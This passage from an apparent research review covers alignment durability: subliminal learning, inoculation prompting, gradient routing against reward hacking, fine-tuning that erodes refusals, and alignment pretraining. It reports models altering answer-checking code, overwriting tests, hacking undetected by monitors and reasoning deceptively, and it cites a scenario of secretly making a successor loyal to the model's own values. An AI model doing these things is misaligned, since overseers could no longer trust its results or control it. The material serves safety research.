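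The theorem explains less about language models. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in open models depends on training a low-rank adapter of the right size and disappears when all the weights are trained. It also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. In one experiment, training raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the training system prompt was present, but only to 12.9% without it.

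*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models. Plain gradient descent did not produce the effect either, even when the training loss was about as low as with Adam. A result that holds for any plain gradient step can't explain why the effect needs an adapter and an adaptive algorithm. Perhaps the first-order push exists in all these cases but is usually too weak to notice, and adapters and Adam amplify it. OpenAI's models also show the effect, but OpenAI has not published its fine-tuning procedure.

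### Inoculation prompting

If narrow training also teaches an unwanted trait, describing that trait in the prompt during training can reduce how much of it the model learns. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after training, the model answered in capitals but still used English. Similarly, training with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

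The proposed reason is that the prompt leaves the update with less to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, and the prompt raises this to 90%. The loss on the answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, falls from about 4.6 to 0.1. The gradient shrinks too, because the answer is already likely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away, meaning that training only has to account for what the prompt has not already made likely.

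Several results fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour did not protect against it. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and a prompt saying that the assistant was Bob then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well for a character who wrote in capitals. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that prompts work better when they bring out the trait more strongly. Nadaf found that an inoculation prompt made the first gradient step push less towards misaligned answers, and that a scrambled version of the prompt had about a tenth of that effect.

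Inoculation seems to tie part of what the model learns to a context, as well as shrinking the update. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally made it identify as Hitler in 31% of answers to a test question. When they used an inoculation prompt during training, most of the resulting models almost never did so without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was restored. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives more of a suppressed trait the closer the model's internal activity is to its activity under the inoculation prompt.

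Inoculation may work better in production. Anthropic's researchers reported that it reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model generated its own training examples, including reasoning. In their tests on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own outputs and 21.6% after training on another model's. With DeepSeek-V3.1, training on outputs that included reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

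### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it against reward hacking when a monitor can detect only some of the hacks. The method, GRAFT, adds two sets of weights to a model. Examples that the monitor flags update only the second set, while all other examples update both. After training, the developer deletes the second set.

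They tested this on a version of the Countdown puzzle in which a model could cheat by altering the code that checked its answer. When they penalised the hacks that a monitor flagged, Qwen3-8B learned to use one that the monitor missed, in about 26% of attempts. When they used GRAFT and then deleted the second set of weights, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted a set of weights without having routed the gradients, the hacking rate was still about 22%.

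In a second experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on a fixed set of coding transcripts. About half of them contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the version trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and 80% for the version without routing. Each method had only one training run. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also found that GRAFT left less reward hacking on every model it tested.

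It is unclear why GRAFT also suppresses hacks that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms:

- **Less exploration:** a model that already earns a high reward from detectable hacks has little reason to discover others.
- **Inoculation:** the discarded weights make undetected hacks likely during training, so those hacks cause smaller updates to the weights that remain.
- **Absorption:** features related to hacking already exist in the discarded weights, so updates strengthen them there and do not create new ones elsewhere.

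Less exploration can't explain the result of the second experiment, because the transcripts were fixed in advance. GRAFT did better there than a method that relies on inoculation by a separately trained adapter, so that kind of inoculation is probably not the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues caution that their evidence for absorption is weak too, because in exploratory tests the sizes of the gradients in the two sets of weights did not differ as clearly as earlier work had reported. GRAFT also works only when detected and undetected hacks have enough in common for what the discarded weights learn from the detected ones to extend to the rest. The same sort of overlap lets a narrow update change other behaviour.

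### Are these correlated traits?

One informal proposal treats emergent misalignment and subliminal learning as correlated traits in the biological sense. Lande's equation, a relative of Price's equation, describes how such traits respond to selection:

Δz = Gβ

In the equation Δz = Gβ, Δz is the change in the average traits, G is the covariance matrix of their heritable variation, and β is the strength of selection on each trait. If selection favours only trait 1, trait 2 still changes by G₁₂β₁. In a network, the inner products between gradients correspond to the entries of G.

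The comparison with genetic correlation is close to exact for the digit classifiers. Kitkana and Arora measured the overlap between two behaviours, and when they removed it, the second behaviour stopped changing. The main difference is that correlations in a population can also come from genes that happen to occur together, which recombination can separate. A network has only one set of weights, so its correlations all come from pleiotropy, where the same weights affect several behaviours.

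The proposal explains emergent misalignment less well. At the start of training, harmless chat pushed Nadaf's model towards misaligned answers more directly than insecure code did. Yet the model gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time after training on a varied mixture of harmless data, compared with 26.9% after training on a similar mixture of bad data. Overlaps at the start of training are therefore a poor guide to which data will cause misalignment. The overlaps also change during training. The complete updates of three misaligned models pointed towards misaligned answers five to seven times less directly than the first step on insecure code did.

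The comparison is more useful for thinking about where the correlations come from. In Draghi and Wagner's simulation, mutations came to change traits in the directions in which the environment varied. Persona features may have a similar origin, because characters in the pretraining text who are harmful in one way are often harmful in others. The correlations behind subliminal learning seem to arise by accident from the weights that teacher and student share. Ordinary training doesn't push the model to remove such correlations unless they raise the training loss.

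A model can show a trait under one prompt and not under another, even though its weights are the same. Genetic correlations can also differ between environments, so this doesn't rule out the comparison with genetics, but a single table of traits would not cover every context. Inoculation prompts act like learning in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of evolution, where selection on the genes weakened once learning could easily supply the missing connections. The prompt supplies the trait, which reduces the pressure on the weights to do so.

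A better test of the proposal would measure the overlaps among many behaviours before fine-tuning, subtract the effect common to all training text, and check whether the remainder predicts which behaviours change. Nadaf's comparison of the same code under two framings comes closest so far. It found the expected difference in the gradients, but the models' answers showed no such difference after 375 training steps.

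## How easily later training undoes alignment fine-tuning

Alignment fine-tuning trains a model to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Developers and their customers often train the model further, for example on medical questions or a company's own documents, and this can weaken the refusals even if the new data are harmless. The durability of the alignment depends on how much additional training is needed to remove it, which data remove it, and what remains in the weights afterwards.

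Many studies measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the rate rose from 0% to more than 50% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

### Training as compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

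The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a good code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units, so training on several datasets amounts to finding one code that compresses all of them.

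Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers, and a finite model can capture only the tree's top layers. A model trained on several datasets learns an average of their trees, weighted by dataset size. They prove that if the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, then as a small new dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data.

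A shorter argument gives the same factor. Suppose training has minimised the total loss |D₁|L₁ + |D₂|L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the two datasets. At the minimum the two gradients cancel, so |D₁|∇L₁ = −|D₂|∇L₂. For any small change to the weights, the one-step formula then gives

ΔL₂ ≈ −k ΔL₁

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger, an update that raises the alignment loss by 0.1 lowers the pretraining loss by only about 0.0001. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness:

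F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here KLᵢ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution is from dataset i.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas developers train in stages and may not use the pretraining data again. A model that has just finished alignment fine-tuning is therefore not at the minimum of the combined loss, and the factor k may not apply to it. The theorem also requires the datasets to be independent and very unequal in size, and their probabilities to follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with identical parameters. Ji and colleagues regard the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

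The theorem also wrongly has the compression of both datasets changing in the same direction. The shorter argument shows that at a joint minimum they must change in opposite directions. The proof gets a different result because it drops a term about as large as the one it keeps for D₁. The text also treats a higher normalised compression rate as worse, although by its definition higher is better. The argument is therefore a reason to expect alignment to be more sensitive to updates than pretrained behaviour is, but whether a given update weakens or strengthens alignment depends on the update's data.

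### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, called resistance and rebound. Resistance means that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it loses the aligned behaviour when it is then trained to do the opposite.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on one dataset and saved it at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for Llama 2 7B on general instructions, and sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 on questions about truthfulness. This is fairly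 weak evidence, because the two directions use different texts and the earlier versions' answers may be easier to predict.

To test for rebound, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe answers in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower, with the decline slowing after the initial drop. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. It also occurred when the negative training came first, so it is not limited to the loss of good behaviour.

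Negative examples teach the opposite behaviour directly, so a falling score doesn't show that the model is returning to its pretrained state. The effect of longer pretraining could also come from the fragility that Springer and colleagues found, which can occur without any pull towards earlier behaviour. The lower final scores after more positive training are harder to explain in either of these ways.

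### A driving force and a rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead calculate how one training step changes a model's alignment score S, the probability that its answer is aligned. The simplest case has answers of one token. Let a be the model's distribution over aligned answers, b its distribution over all other answers, and p the distribution of answers in the new training data. Let K be the neural tangent kernel for the model's output scores. Then

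ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S)(F_drive + F_rebound)

F_drive = (a − b)ᵀKp

F_rebound = −S(a − b)ᵀKa + (1 − S)(b − a)ᵀKb

The formulas are easier to interpret if training on one answer has no effect on the scores of others, which makes K the identity matrix:

F_drive = a · p − b · p

F_rebound = −S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²

The driving force is positive if the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model's current outputs. It arises because training the model towards new answers also trains it away from its current ones.

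The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always uses the same refusal and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. Suppose two models, one of each kind, both start with a score S of 0.9, and their other answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. The rebound force is −0.89 for the model with one refusal and −0.08 for the model with ten, so on new data with no driving force, the first would lose its alignment about 11 times as fast.

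This differs from elasticity because no term in the formula pulls the model towards its pretrained state. In the simplified case, the rebound force vanishes when S = Σbᵢ² / (Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²), regardless of how the model behaved before alignment. Pretraining affects the force only by influencing the kernel and the model's current answers.

For longer answers, the full formula adds up the contributions of all the tokens. It covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and it assumes that the kernel keeps roughly the same proportions. Other researchers have measured small changes in the kernel during fine-tuning, which is consistent with this assumption, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

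### Equal scores, different rates of relapse

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The first set contained a single fixed refusal, the second a mix of ten refusals, the third answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth those same answers rewritten in ten styles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on each set, then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

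Models trained on narrower answers lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal safety rates. This also happened with the ordinary instructions, which should exert little driving force. The four sets probably also differ in other ways, such as answer length. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so they describe the results as consistent with the theory.

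A second experiment looked for what remains after a behaviour has disappeared. It had three stages:

1. The researchers trained models on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps.
2. They trained the models on unsafe answers and picked the version whose safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value.
3. They trained that version on the safe answers again.

Models with more training in the first stage relearned the safe behaviour faster, although all started the third stage with almost the same safety rate. The same happened with film reviews and with emergent misalignment, where the models relearned harmful behaviour faster. A corrected model may therefore look normal but still be easy to make misaligned again.

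The probabilities the models gave the first-stage answers also showed traces of the earlier training. For Gemma 2 2B, the typical probability per token was 25% in the original model. At the matched point in the second stage, it was 32% in models first given 128 steps of safety training and 35% in those given 1,024. These differences would have disappeared if the models had fully returned to their pretrained state.

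Some of the rise may reflect the subject or style of the answers rather than their safety. The researchers also matched the models by score, so models with more safety training may have needed more reverse training to reach the same score. Still, the result is a realistic counterpart to the two versions of the two-weight model.

### Which examples do the most damage

Harmless training examples differ greatly in how much they weaken a model's safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, by the size of each example's gradient in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 3,000 examples from different parts of the ranking.

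| Examples used for fine-tuning | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The largest gradients were mostly due to the format of the answers. Answers in the examples with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median, and many were classifications or short facts. An aligned model tends to write at length, so a one-word answer produces a large error even if the content is harmless.

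Fine-tuning on these examples also moved the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned version, measured by KL divergence. Bach and colleagues interpret this as elastic reversion, but some of the movement may be a return to a less chatty style, which would not in itself make a model less safe. They also checked whether the largest gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. In the last layer, the largest gradients pointed that way slightly more than moderate gradients did, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41 for the components that showed the effect most clearly. The middle layers did not show this effect.

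Step size does not seem to explain the damage. When Qwen2.5 7B learned four tasks in a row, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average attack success rate of 36.7%. Limiting gradient size reduced this only to 31.2%, while training on examples with gradients near the median size reduced it to 10.2%. Training on examples with the smallest gradients reduced it further, to 8.4%, but the model did slightly worse on the tasks.

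Bach and colleagues also measured how well safety survived random changes to the weights. Earlier work had found that safety barely changes within a certain distance of the aligned weights, a region called the safety basin, and collapses beyond it, whereas a model's abilities decline gradually. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients left 62–72% of the original safety margin, averaged over random changes, compared with 83–88% for examples near the median. Some of the damage may therefore go unnoticed until a later update moves the model out of the basin.

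The direction of an example's gradient should matter as well as its length. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested the effect of direction by choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. For one aligned model, this lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the rate stayed above 52% for every model tested. Direction therefore affects how much damage fine-tuning does, but general drift in the weights is enough to cause much of it.

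Other results suggest that some harmless data can even improve safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples made models safer than before.

Filters for toxic text are of little use here, because harmless-looking examples pass them easily, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradients to find such examples in datasets of about a million, and finds that examples with very different content can produce similar updates. It also presents SafeTulu, a version of the public Tulu 3 training data without the 20% of examples whose gradients most closely match those of unsafe responses.

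### Decisions that resist instructions

Some trained behaviour seems hard to change, even for a legitimate operator. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B moderate health claims and social media posts by answering "remove" or "allow". They recorded each model's decisions without a policy, then gave it a more permissive or a stricter policy in the system prompt. They counted every initial "remove" as a conflict with the permissive policy and every initial "allow" as a conflict with the strict one.

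The system prompt changed between 10.2% and 80.0% of these decisions, depending on the model, subject and policy. The researchers then fine-tuned a low-rank adapter on examples labelled according to the new policy. In six of eight cases, fine-tuning changed fewer decisions than the prompt had. For the strict policy on posts, the prompt changed 48.0% of Llama's decisions and fine-tuning changed 21.3%. For Mistral, the shares were 58.1% and 11.6%.

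Much of this apparent resistance is compliance with the policy. The fine-tuning labels for the strict policy still allow posts that are neither hateful nor offensive, but the measure counts a model as resisting when it keeps allowing them. The figures for Llama imply that 99 of its 127 supposed conflicts were posts of this kind. The model removed 37 of them with the prompt but only five after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made it more accurate. On the other 28 posts, which were hateful or offensive and which the policy required it to treat differently, the model changed its decision 24 times with the prompt and 22 times after fine-tuning.

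The next table includes only cases where the policy's labels required a different decision. It shows how often the system prompt produced one.

| Initial decision and required change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an offensive post, should allow it | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Removed a partly true health claim, should allow it | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Allowed an offensive post, should remove it | 87.5% | 100% |
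| Allowed a false health claim, should remove it | 17.2% | 82.9% |

The figures for allowed offensive posts come from only 24 cases for Llama and 13 for Mistral. Llama's failure to remove false health claims is the most striking result, but it may have occurred because the model could not identify the claims as false. Llama also kept removing a third of the offensive posts that the permissive policy allowed, which is better evidence that a trained decision can persist despite a contrary instruction.

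The evidence that fine-tuning strengthens such decisions is weak. Barreto and colleagues don't give a full breakdown by type of content after fine-tuning, and three of the four runs on health claims had only about 520 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. Their analysis of individual cases is more informative. It used TRAK, which estimates the influence of training examples by comparing gradients. By this measure, the fine-tuning data usually had less influence on decisions that did not change, which fits the one-step formula. In six of eight conditions, a changed decision had a higher influence score than an unchanged one at least 85% of the time.

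These results are compatible with refusals being fragile. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so a decision that survives one may still disappear with further training. An update can also change one behaviour through overlapping gradients without changing another.

### In what sense safety training is shallow

An older explanation for fragility is that safety training changes very little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls alignment shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the output, just enough to start a refusal. An unaligned model can become about as safe in tests as an aligned one if it is made more likely to begin with refusal words, but this protection fails once an answer has begun in some other way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current language models as shallow.

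Huang and colleagues' formula may explain why alignment would concentrate at the start of an answer. For longer answers, the factor S(1 − S) applies to each token separately, with S calculated from the text so far. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply before it begins, the factor is 0.25. Once it has written the first words of a refusal, S might be 0.99, and the factor falls to about 0.01. Changes to later tokens then have little effect on whether the whole answer is safe. This might also help explain the harm from short answers in Bach and colleagues' experiments, because all the tokens in a short answer are near the beginning, where the model starts to refuse or comply. No one seems to have tested this connection.

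But a model can have deeper information about safety even when the change in its output is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply at points partway through an answer. A linear probe at those tokens could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer further into the answer. So a model can continue a harmful answer while its internal activity still contains information that the answer is harmful.

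The shallow view also does not fully account for the traces that Huang and colleagues found after reverse training, since models that had lost the safe behaviour still relearned it faster. The view is better at explaining why refusals are easy to bypass or remove than at explaining what remains in the weights.

Shallowness may also depend on the training method. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the conversation and reach an explicit decision before it responds. The aligned and unaligned versions of that model differ throughout the assessment, and most near the decision, rather than mainly in the first few tokens.

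## Whether earlier training can make alignment last

Earlier training affects how quickly a model loses its alignment, so developers could try to prepare a model's weights before anyone fine-tunes it further. They can choose the pretraining data, leave out dangerous knowledge, or use meta-learning to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. Each approach has had some success, mostly against the kinds of update the researchers had in mind. These approaches may also make a model harder to correct.

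### The last window of pretraining

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether models that behave alike can differ in how much alignment they later lose. They made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion weights, after it had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount used before. One copy got ordinary web text. The other five got, respectively, web text with a different filter, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematical text, and synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

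All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 instruction examples, some of which taught refusals. Afterwards, no copy's refusal rate differed significantly from the safety copy's. The web and safety copies also scored within about one point of each other on general ability and on following instructions.

The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The 60,000 pairs rewarded helpfulness, and refusals declined as a side effect. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests. It includes a version that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to fine-tuning.

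| Harmful requests | No extra window | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The copy whose training ended on safety text lost about a quarter less than the copy whose training ended on web text, even though it refused slightly fewer harmful requests before DPO (88.2% versus 89.5%).

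The filtered web text and the mathematical text gave no protection. The discussions of how AI should behave had no consistent effect, even though they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety copy probably wasn't just imitating refusal phrases. Synthetic educational text helped on two of the three sets, and that copy's refusal rate after DPO did not differ significantly from the safety copy's. With only three runs per copy, it is hard to tell how much the protection depends on using safety text in particular.

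The position of the safety text mattered as much as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on 500 million tokens each of the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. After DPO, refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. The protection is therefore easy to lose, since 500 million tokens of ordinary web text erased it.

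Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety copy's by 6.1. On the Countdown number puzzle, both copies again learned equally well, but refusals fell by 18.2 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy. The safety window therefore made refusals more durable without making the model slower to learn these tasks.

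The effect also appeared in another model, Pythia-1B, at about 50 billion tokens. DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points after the web window and 10.5 points after the safety window. Lu and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only, because the two Pythia copies' refusal rates were less closely matched before DPO, at 84.3% and 79.6%.

The cause is unknown. In the one run examined, DPO moved the weights of both copies equally far. Under the one-step formula, the difference between the copies must therefore come from the direction of the updates or from how strongly refusals depend on the weights that changed. A probe for a refusal-related direction in the model's activity did not clearly separate the two copies.

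The effect shrank when the window was a smaller part of pretraining:

| Pretraining before the 500-million-token window | Window as a share of that | Refusals saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Part of the decline may also be because the 4-trillion-token model had less loss for a safety window to prevent. After DPO, its web copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests, so it can have lost at most 15 points. This also suggests that longer pretraining can make refusals more durable, even though overtraining can make other abilities more fragile. But the share seems to matter in itself. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, a window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, while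 one of 5 million had almost none.

If the window's effect depends on its share of training tokens, commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens, would need a window of tens of billions. Lu and colleagues have not tested a window that large.

### Documents about reward hacking

A developer can also add documents that describe how AI systems behave, since a model may internalise their content. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such documents affect reward hacking.

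Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents about a fictional world. In one set, Claude always reward hacks when it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. Each pretrained model was then trained on one of the sets, for three passes through 150 million or 92 million tokens.

The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% with the second. A Claude Haiku model's rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% with the second. Most of the smaller models changed similarly, but one did not hack more after the first set and another did not hack less after the second. The share of the largest model's private reasoning that was about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set.

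Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models various kinds of realistic post-training, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. This removed nearly all of the most harmful effects. Before post-training, the model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the original model, and it was also more deceptive than the original. After post-training, the rate of overwriting was at or near zero, and only one kind of post-training left a slight rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning removed more of the documents' influence than reinforcement learning did.

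A further experiment suggests that the documents can change the outcome of later training even after their visible effects have mostly disappeared. After supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness, none of the models reasoned about reward often. The researchers then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded both proper solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The test was small, and the post describes its results as preliminary.

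### Alignment during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment in which they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then put them through midtraining, a shorter stage with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For two of the models, about 1% of the data in both stages was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. They trained a third model on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI.

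The researchers tested the models on more than 4,000 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Some scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks, for which the researchers had made no synthetic documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

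| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to the textbook questions. The documents about misaligned AI had little effect, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains a lot of similar material.

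All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The gap had shrunk from 36 to 25 points.

This was a mild test of durability because the post-training barely addressed the behaviour being evaluated. Its safety examples were mainly about misuse and toxic requests, while the evaluation scenarios were about deception and seeking power. The benefit lasted through training on other matters, but nobody trained the model towards the misaligned choices to see how fast it would change. Alignment pretraining also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, where the later training data do encourage bad behaviour.

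Adding the documents only late in training gave most of the benefit. In one comparison after post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in an extra stage covering the last 1%, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Each version was trained only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of how a model would act in a long task.

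### When the benefit washes out

A smaller study found that alignment was much less durable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers that favoured animals. They then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated instructions and scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

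| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the large initial difference doesn't show that documents are a better format. The second copy's score also rose with unrelated training, which suggests that the test partly measures general skill at answering questions. Even so, the first copy lost nearly 25 points, and its advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples.

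Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they added the documents after instruction tuning instead of before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion scores in another of their experiments, where they trained a base model on the documents before any instruction tuning. The quantity of documents may matter more. Tice and colleagues trained even their late-stage models on about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. Tice and colleagues also trained all the weights, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a low-rank adapter.

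The behaviour that later training targets probably matters too. Hu and colleagues trained directly against dishonest and harmful behaviour, and most of the documents' effect disappeared. Most of it remained when Tice and colleagues used safety data about other risks. If this is the main reason the results differ, the documents give a model a good starting point, but nothing yet shows that they also make it resist training in the opposite direction.

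### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public (an open-weight model), and the developer cannot recall the copies. Fine-tuning can quickly revive knowledge that safety training has only taught a model not to use. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models that had never learned the knowledge.

They filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons and tested the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about related but less dangerous topics. The filter flagged documents with at least two keywords from a list. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents to avoid removing harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered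 models did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still did worse on the questions than the unfiltered one. The researchers estimate that filtering resists such training more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

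Fine-tuning that removes refusals only has to change whether the model uses what it knows. If a subject was filtered out of the model's training data, fine-tuning has to teach the subject itself, which takes many examples. In terms of evolvability, most of the changes that would make the filtered model useful on that subject take more training to reach.

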